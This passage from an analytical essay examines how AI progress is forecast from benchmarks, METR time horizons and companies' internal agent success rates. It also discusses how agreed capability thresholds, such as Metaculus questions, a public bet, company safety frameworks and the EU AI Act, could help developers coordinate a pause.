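However, some checkable problems are extremely hard, as Scholl acknowledges. Mathematicians know what would count as solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but most of these have remained unsolved for decades, and solving one would demand more than most research does.

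Clear criteria don't guarantee that AI will do well, either. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, so training time measures progress. Since May 2024 they have cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates very roughly that people spend $2,500 on each 1%, so the best model's gain would have cost people less than $4,000.

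In its post on the experiment, METR (2026) explains that announcements of AI improving an algorithm are hard to interpret because outsiders seldom know how much human effort would have achieved the same improvement, and because people are more likely to report successes than failures. The experiment's fixed budget and comparison with human costs reduce both problems, but only for one unusually tidy project.

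Even in the speedrun, the measured time didn't show whether a contribution was worth keeping. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be included, though many weren't very original. This is one person's judgement, but the problem is general, because a project's maintainers may refuse code that passes its tests.

Benchmark bias is probably real, but a forecaster can't correct for it without knowing how large it is. Whether a program can grade a task is also only one of the things that affect how well AI does on it.

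### Benchmarks and gaps

A forecaster who accepts that a benchmark leaves things out can try to list them. This is the idea behind "benchmarks and gaps", the AI Futures Project's second method for *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland's early version had five steps:

1. Define the target event. Lifland chose AI that makes algorithmic progress five times as fast as it would be without any AI built after 2024. He thought that automating nearly all research engineering would achieve this, if the AI also had at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company.
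2. Choose the most relevant benchmark. He chose RE-Bench, which consists of seven difficult machine-learning engineering tasks, such as turning GPT-2 into a chatbot.
3. Forecast when AI will saturate it. He gave a chance of roughly 50% by the end of 2025.
4. List the gaps between the benchmark and the real job. His main ones were longer tasks, slower or vaguer feedback, large codebases, and becoming much cheaper or faster than people. He also allowed for gaps he hadn't thought of.
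5. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the pace of 2024, then adjust for changes in computing power and for AI's help with research.

Lifland considered it quite plausible that AI would close the gaps by the end of 2028.

Only the third step extends a benchmark curve. The fifth step can use data on how fast AI has been closing some of the gaps, but Lifland said that these data were very limited and that he had to make many judgement calls. He added that the data don't come close to refuting someone who expects the gaps to take far longer to close.

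Each gap is a small causal claim about the job. A forecaster who lists large codebases, for example, is claiming that an AI able to do a RE-Bench task would fail at similar work inside a company because there is too much code to keep track of. Researchers could test this by setting the same task in a small codebase and a large one. The method therefore needs no causal model of intelligence, but it does need an account of what makes the job hard, and the forecast will miss any difficulty that account leaves out.

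The forecaster also has to decide how the gaps combine. Suppose four gaps would take 8, 6, 6 and 4 months to close. The event comes 24 months after saturation if developers close them one after another, and 8 months after if they work on all four at once. Overlooking a gap can matter more than this choice, since one that takes five years to close makes careful estimates of the others almost irrelevant.

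One critic thought the list omitted one such gap, the invention of new concepts. RE-Bench tests fairly straightforward engineering. If new concepts are needed to build AI that can invent its own, automated engineers may not speed up the part of research that matters. The critic's example was belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of related facts, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982. It needs hardly any computing power, so faster engineering wouldn't obviously have led to it sooner.

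The example supports both sides. Robert Gallager had published the same basic method in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data, without noticing its wider use. An AI that could read every paper with a given problem in mind might have made the connection years before Pearl did. Some new concepts may therefore depend on searching existing work, which AI can do easily, but somebody still had to invent Gallager's method.

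Daniel Kokotajlo called the proposed gap a mediocre addition to the list. He argued that experts had repeatedly named things language models would never do without a new approach, and the models had then done them. He wanted a way to measure progress on "new concepts" before giving the distinction much weight. Lifland granted that the method wouldn't be very informative if AI needed another breakthrough as large as language models and benchmark trends gave no information about such breakthroughs. Lifland and the critic disagreed about what research requires, and a higher score on RE-Bench wouldn't have settled that.

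### METR's tasks and the people who timed them

A list in METR's original paper could be a starting point for identifying gaps between the test tasks and the event being predicted. A program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and the environment mostly stays the same while the AI works. Few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

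Nathan Witkin concludes in Transformer, from these differences and from METR's methods, that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon transform the economy. He points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. That would have been a useful warning about those models, but a success rate depends on how long the tasks are, and forecasters also need to know how fast it is rising. METR found that it was rising at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

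Witkin also examined whether the models could have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A public solution makes a success harder to interpret because the model may have memorised it. If newer models had memorised more solutions than older ones, that would also distort the trend.

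Witkin's most serious complaint is about the people whose times METR used. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the 97 tasks had only about three successful human attempts each. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although the bonuses Witkin describes encourage speed. Someone earning $100 an hour on a task that takes two hours on average would get an extra $100 for succeeding and another $200 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn them $100 but might lose them the $200 bonus.

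These problems make METR's horizons less certain but have a limited effect on predicted dates. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months if the horizon doubles every 89 days. Including the ordinary uncertainty in those times widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Witkin's complaints about realism are harder to answer by reanalysing METR's tasks, because that can't show how well AI does work that the tasks leave out.

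### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Two AI companies now provide data on real work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

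Naam compares such figures with the horizons that METR's trend implies. METR hasn't reliably measured the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the models in use are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best models available on 1 September, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

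Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. A rough calculation from OpenAI's own success rates supports the first of these. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness, and two success rates are enough to determine both. If the shorter tasks take 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges), the results are:

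| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's figure for OpenAI is therefore believable. For Google, he relies on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He has no comparable figures for Anthropic, which has published less detail about its work.

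The gap depends heavily on the success rate. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a test horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so the matching 50% horizon would be 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

Impossible tasks could explain part of this difference, an objection that Naam discusses. If 10% of the tasks that researchers give to agents were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% of the rest to reach 50%. Impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon, for reasons unrelated to any weakness in the AI.

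The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR defines a task's length as the time it would take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) refers only to the estimated time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who knows the project, the same job would count as much shorter. When METR compared contractors with its own staff, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Correcting for that would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly 2-fold to 7-fold.

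According to the September edition, OpenAI judged success by having an AI agent classify the outcomes of real sessions, and it left out those the agent was uncertain about. Nobody timed people on the same tasks. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, so a success in that data often meant that a person and an agent had worked together. The November figures, by contrast, are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

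Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Benchmark bias doesn't neatly explain this pattern, because agents did badly at writing code to run models, much of which a program can check, and did well at communication, which is much harder to mark automatically. The communication tasks may have been easier, or the classifier may have been more likely to accept a plausible message than code.

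According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if staff now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. When the company asked where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come from, staff mostly credited people, though one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas. These answers somewhat support the critic who wanted new concepts on the list of gaps.

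Naam is right that a horizon measured on test tasks is a poor guide to how long an AI can work alone inside a company. METR doesn't claim otherwise. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and the factor of 33 in his comparison is about one and a half orders of magnitude. The comparison is a stronger objection to forecasters who treat METR's horizon as a measure of ability at work.

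### A constant gap and a growing one

A constant 33-fold gap delays a forecast by about five doublings (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04). This delay is 15 months if each doubling takes 89 days, and almost three years at METR's long-run rate of 207 days per doubling.

A growing gap also changes the slope. If the test horizon doubles every *T* days and the gap doubles every *G* days, the doubling time *W* of the horizon at work follows from

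1/W = 1/T − 1/G

With *T* at 89 days and *G* at 178, *W* is 178 days, so the horizon at work grows at half the rate of the test horizon. Suppose that the test horizon is now 6.6 hours and the horizon at work is 12 minutes, both at 80% success. The time until AI can handle a working month of 167 hours in real work is then:

| Gap between test and work | Time to a one-month horizon at work |
|---|---|
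| No gap | 14 months |
| Stays at 33 | 28 months |
| Starts at 33 and doubles every 178 days | 57 months |

Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The calculation from OpenAI's success rates gives a similar result for March to October, when the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. That would mean doubling every 19 months, and at that pace a one-month horizon at work would be about 15 years away.

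This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, though. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been 9 minutes instead of 13, the doubling time about eight months, and the wait about six years. Both March success rates were far below 80%, so the calculation has to extend the curve a long way to reach that level.

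The 50% horizon at work is safer to calculate because it is closer to the data. It grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. If the test horizon doubled every 89 days, it grew by about twice that factor over the same period, and the gap between the two doubled. If it doubled every 207 days, it grew less than the work horizon, and the gap shrank. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing set of tasks, can't establish whether the gap is growing.

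Even if autonomous work is a long way off, other target events may come sooner. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. People evidently find agents valuable even when the agents fail more than half the time. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. AI could therefore speed up research substantially while its 80% horizon at work is still short. This doesn't apply to full automation, because nobody would be there to catch the failures.

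### An audit of the public evidence

To estimate such gaps properly, a forecaster needs test scores, resources and workplace results for the same systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public records up to 12 August 2026, but found that this required strong extra assumptions and audited the records instead.

Costa selected 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only seven had both a METR 50% horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. All the systems in his sample with METR horizons were closed, and companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use to train closed models. Training estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who wants to link computing power to horizons therefore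 has to rely on a few older systems that were not chosen for that purpose.

Most of the evidence also comes from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. These results share tasks and methods, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says the audit was possible because METR was open about its limitations.

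Replacing a benchmark with a new version can change the trend even if the models stay the same. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the original and the revised set of tasks. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Changing the test would therefore be enough to turn a doubling time of 120 days into about 100 days. The effect may be smaller, since METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 fell by only about 5% between the two versions. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both.

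The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its percentages describe a selected sample of public evidence. AI companies may have much better internal records. Costa wants forecasters to state the exact event, the version of the benchmark, the harness and the computing budget, and to check their method against past data. He doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible.

His record contains little direct evidence on how test results carry over to work. Of the 71 quantitative results, 62 are benchmark scores and only four are field experiments, which study how AI affects people's actual jobs. OpenAI's success rates on real tasks appeared after his cut-off date, and they cover one company over less than a year.

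## Thresholds as a means of coordination

Costa found little evidence connecting test scores to real work. This is a serious problem for anyone predicting AI timelines, but it may matter less to people who only need a shared signal. If AI companies and governments agreed on precautions to take once any system reached a certain score, the score could help them act at the same time even if it measured intelligence badly. A threshold-crossing benchmark is one that people use only to tell whether AI has reached a level they chose in advance.

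### Smoke and fire alarms

Much of this debate goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of those who sat alone, 75% responded. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm while checking how the others react, and the others look calm for the same reason.

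In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps people coordinate by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it, everyone knows that the others hear it, and so on. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But an alarm lets people leave the building without looking foolish.

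Yudkowsky argued that nothing would play this role for AGI until AGI itself existed, because people would always be able to dispute the signs. One reason is that AI tends to first master the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about how easy chess is for a machine than about progress towards AGI. He also offered a test for people who feel too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI by some date, which is to imagine that everyone else believed the same and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about AGI wasn't holding them back.

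Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, disagrees about how alarms work. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but moved quickly once someone in a vest told them to go. Grace suspects that people often leave because an authority decided long ago that they must, and staying would mean arguing with the university police. Whoever wrote that rule did so calmly and from a distance, with no risk of looking scared.

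Grace also doubts that groups need a single alarm. Concern usually grows as people compare impressions and a few of them risk embarrassment. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA spread this way before the Asilomar conference, although some scientists opposed it to the end. One critic replied that the same gradual process worked badly for COVID-19.

But Grace's practical advice fits Yudkowsky's concern. She reasons that people build fire alarms, so they could build one for AI. She recommends finding measurable benchmarks ahead of time, getting authorities to agree on what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow, and publicising how far away they are. She adds that the measure of risk that sets off the alarm "needn't be accurate at all".

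### A game for two companies

A simple game shows when this is right. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to pause work on a risky kind of system. If both pause, each gains 4. A company that pauses alone loses 6, because its rival takes its customers and the danger remains. A company that carries on gets 0 whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other company pauses, the expected gain from pausing is

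4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

Pausing has a positive expected result for a company only if *p*, the probability that the other company pauses, is above 60%. Both companies would be better off pausing together, but if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of pausing, the expected result is −1, and both carry on.

More accurate private estimates of the danger may not help companies coordinate a pause. Suppose two companies each privately rate the danger from 0 to 100, and each plans to pause if its own rating is above 70. Their ratings are fairly accurate but differ slightly. A company whose rating is barely above 70 thinks its rival's is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. It therefore gives the rival roughly a 50% chance of pausing, and carries on. If both companies raised the cutoff to 75, a company at 75 would face the same odds. Making both estimates ten times as accurate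 wouldn't change the odds for a company right at the cutoff either. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analysed games of this kind in 1993.

In practice, the gain from a joint pause would probably grow with the danger. If a company thought the other was as likely to pause as not, it would pause once that gain exceeded 6, the loss from pausing alone. Companies relying on private estimates can therefore both pause, but only at a higher level of danger than the level at which a joint pause starts to benefit them both.

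A public score avoids this because both companies see the same number. Suppose they have promised to pause when any system scores 70% on an agreed test, and each thinks the other is 80% likely to keep its promise. Pausing is then worth 10 × 0.8 − 6 = 2, so both pause. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the test measures intelligence.

If each company gives the other only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, both carry on after the crossing as they did before. A regulator could help by fining companies that carry on. With a fine of 3, pausing is better when 10*p* − 6 is greater than −3, so *p* only has to be above 30%. With a fine of more than 6, a company would pause even if it was sure that its rival wouldn't. This supports Grace's view that alarms get much of their force from authority.

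### What a threshold needs

For a threshold to work in this way, it has to meet five conditions:

- It is public, so that everyone who should act sees the result and knows that the others see it too.
- Outsiders can check it, or each company will have to guess whether its rival accepts the result.
- The parties fix it beforehand, when agreeing to it costs little and doesn't make anyone look frightened.
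- Developers can't easily game it, either by training for the test or by staying just below the line.
- The parties have tied it to a response, so that a crossing tells them what to do.

A dispute over the result alone can prevent a joint pause. If there is a 70% chance that the rival accepts that a crossing has happened, and an 80% chance that it then keeps its promise, the chance that it pauses, *p*, is only 56%, below the 60% needed. The date of an observed crossing can depend on the harness, though not on the units of the score. For example, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed a 90% line on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but not with the other.

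It is easy to set a threshold without planning how to respond when it is crossed. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether events will raise more alarm about AI, but argues that people aren't prepared to take full advantage of such events.

The conditions can also conflict. In 2022, the forecasting website Metaculus proposed an annual event to test the most general AI systems available. It wanted the event to be a focal point for discussion about AGI and to give forecasters feedback. The organisers would change the tasks each year without telling developers what they were, so that nobody could train for them, but a score of 60% might then mean something different from one year to the next. The organisers could instead fix the procedure for choosing tasks, although outsiders would find it harder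 to check that the difficulty had stayed the same.

When Metaculus posted a version of its proposal to LessWrong, a commenter thought the event could be a "legible fire alarm for AGI". However, Metaculus wanted to rank systems by how general they were rather than produce a yes-or-no result, and its proposal didn't specify what anyone should do at a given score. To use it as an alarm, someone would have had to add a threshold and a response.

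Another commenter raised a practical problem with secrecy. Companies want to keep their models private and testers their questions, but a company can record the questions when testers send them to its model. The commenter suggested that companies could agree not to record the questions. Other people would then have to trust the companies to keep that agreement.

The most serious objection was that a famous benchmark might encourage developers to raise their scores and so speed up AI. One commenter raised this concern, and at least three people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities shared it. They held this view only weakly, and Metaculus called the concern valid. It applies to any public threshold meant as a warning, because some companies may treat the threshold as a target.

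### Two thresholds called AGI

Metaculus also hosts two questions whose dates people often quote as forecasts of AGI. Each defines AGI through a list of tests that a single system must pass.

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the easier question, about a "weakly general" system. The system must pass the type of Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play, and it must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense makes this clear.

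According to an early 2026 copy from Metaculus, the harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The system also needs general robotic abilities.

In December 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. The median was May 2027 in July 2025, April 2028 in April 2026, and August 2028 in July 2026, so it stayed about two years away for more than a year and a half.

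The median forecast for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also moved. It was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 six months later, and June 2033 by October 2025. In July 2026 it was slightly earlier, at October 2032. These forecasts became later during a period when, as Todd found, most forecasters underestimated AI progress.

The wording of the criteria may explain part of this. Large models train on so much text that they have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely disclose their training data. A judge in the Turing test could expose a commercial model by asking for something its developer forbids. One critic argued that forecasters are predicting when a system will meet these particular criteria, which may be very different from when weak AGI arrives.

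The criteria could mislead in either direction. Another critic pointed out that a company could probably fine-tune an existing language model to do all the tasks in the easier question, without making it dangerous. But an AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would change the economy and still fail to meet the harder question's criteria.

A forecast also makes a worse trigger than a test result, because later changes in opinion can reverse a forecast but not the fact that a system has passed a test. Suppose a government had promised to act whenever the median forecast for weak AGI was less than two years away. It would have had to act in July 2025, when the median was 22 months away, but not in July 2026, when it was 25 months away.

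### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Its title urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Barnett and Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026, or three-to-one odds in their favour for 2030. One person took the first bet for $500, and another took the second, putting up $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500.

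Barnett later went through the milestones and found that most had been poorly chosen:

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects | scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or one costing $1 billion | easily reached if the existing trend lasted another 3.5 years |
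| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | about 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | incorrect programs could pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | possibly easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that handles dishes reliably at close to human speed | still a reasonable prediction |
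| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | not very far, since most people drive much more in a lifetime |

Barnett could have found some of these flaws before he offered the bet. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. In mid-2022, after Google's Minerva model scored over 50%, he downloaded the questions and saw how simple many of them were. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%. But he said his main lesson was that the test had been easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

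Yudkowsky described this problem using the example of chess. When AI passes a test sooner than expected, people reasonably conclude both that AI is better than they thought and that the test was easier. Someone who wants to avoid acting can always emphasise the second conclusion, and others can't easily tell whether that person is being honest.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both at least two years before the first deadline. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required 80% in every subject, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had reached that. When someone asked whether a large computer planned by the British government would meet the $1 billion condition, Barnett answered that the condition concerned the cost of a training run, not of the hardware. He said he was thinking of paying early because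 he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. These questions arose even though the bet had detailed written criteria and little money at stake, so a threshold that could halt a company's most valuable project would probably lead to much fiercer disputes.

The concessions also didn't settle the argument behind the bet. One commenter thought Barnett should now accept the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, but Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He saw a good chance that it would come in the 2030s if there were no major delays, but his median was later because regulation, war or other setbacks might slow it.

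When Barnett took the bet, he had already said that he expected to lose the 2030 version and that he saw a huge gap between success on benchmarks and large economic effects, so this was probably not a case of moving the goalposts. The two sides had agreed on how to recognise when a threshold had been crossed and on a payment if it was, but not on what crossing it would mean or on any other response. Another commenter had complained that the offer didn't say what anyone should do once AI passed the milestones.

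### Thresholds with consequences

Some AI companies have tied thresholds to precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. This threshold is a description rather than a test score, so OpenAI has to judge from its evidence whether a model has reached it.

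In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model's system card describes this classification as a precaution. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra and had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities.

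The threshold evidently affected what OpenAI did, and OpenAI sensibly took precautions before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the evidence and chose the response itself, and none of this required its competitors to do anything. The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's commitment therefore depended partly on how its rivals behaved, as in the game.

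Anthropic's experience is an even closer match. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

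In the game, a company with a long lead might lose only 1 by pausing alone, so it would pause if it thought its rival was more than 20% likely to join in. A company without a lead would still lose 6, so it would pause only if it thought that chance was more than 60%. Anthropic's change therefore makes sense for a company that doubts its rivals. But it also gives those rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause, which makes a joint pause less likely.

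The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that a company can't withdraw. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for such risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers for breaking these rules, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The presumption doesn't depend on benchmark results, although the Commission can use them, among other criteria, to designate models below the threshold.

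A developer can count operations before training begins, while a benchmark needs a finished model. There is also no test for the model to cheat on. The public often can't check the figure, as Costa's audit showed, but the Commission can demand the information.

The main weakness of a training threshold is that the same number of operations produces better models every year. If better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective annually, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computing power that a finished model uses to reason through a task.

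The Commission can change the threshold, but to choose a new one well, it would need to estimate how computing power and algorithms contribute to the abilities it worries about. That requires at least a rough causal model of progress, though not of intelligence.

### Where to draw the line

Grace's remark that an alarm needn't be accurate holds in the game only because a joint pause is always worth 4. Suppose instead that it is worth 4 if the danger is near, but costs each company 2 if the danger is far off, because both delay useful products for nothing. If *q* is the chance that the danger is near when a system crosses the threshold, a pause that both companies are certain to join is worth

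4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

This is positive only if *q* is above a third. If each company gives the other an 80% chance of pausing, and still loses 6 by pausing alone, the expected gain is

0.8 × (6q − 2) − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8q − 2.8

Now *q* has to be above 58%. Companies that trust each other less therefore need a more accurate threshold.

Theory matters here because it affects *q*. The forecaster in the Bayes' rule example starts with a 20% chance that the full automation of AI research is near. If this is the danger in question, an alarm that went off at random would leave the estimate at 20%, and a pause would lose 0.8 on average, even with perfect trust. When the forecaster was sure that the test required similar abilities to research, a pass raised the estimate to 43%, which is enough to justify a pause that both companies are certain to join. With even odds on that theory, the estimate rose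 only to 28%, which isn't enough. Doubt about what a test measures can therefore make a crossing insufficient reason to pause, even if it is public and undisputed.

False alarms also reduce trust. Grace recalls evacuating an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire. If an unnecessary pause cut each company's confidence in the other from 80% to 55%, neither would pause the next time a threshold was crossed, even if the danger was certain.

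A threshold can also leave too little time to respond. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first model treated as High in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. A government that had waited for the first model before drafting a law would probably still have been drafting it when the second arrived. An earlier threshold would give people more time, but they would have to be more confident that the ability it tests leads to the dangerous one.

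Choosing a threshold still takes less theory than predicting a date, because nobody has to fit a curve or decide how much one point on a scale is worth. People do need reason to believe that AI will cross the threshold long enough before the danger arrives for the planned response to work, but not so early that they respond unnecessarily.

Testers can test for some dangerous abilities almost directly. For example, they can find out whether a model can break into well-defended computers by letting it attack copies of them, without any account of what intelligence is. But a model that succeeds already has the dangerous ability, so the response can only limit who uses the model and how.

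Full automation of AI research can't be tested this directly in advance, so people have to choose an earlier sign. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could be an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores, and no joint response followed. The same page lists chess, Go, the Turing test and art as earlier milestones that many people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, but that most people didn't treat that way when AI reached them.

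If people agreed that mathematical skill will soon lead to general reasoning, they would share a causal belief about AI. They could coordinate on that belief without good evidence, but they might then pause years too early or too late. They can at least avoid some bad choices by examining a test before they agree to it, whereas Barnett examined MATH only after making his bet. They could also decide in advance what evidence would show that a test was too easy, and who would judge that evidence, so that nobody could change the threshold alone after a system had crossed it.
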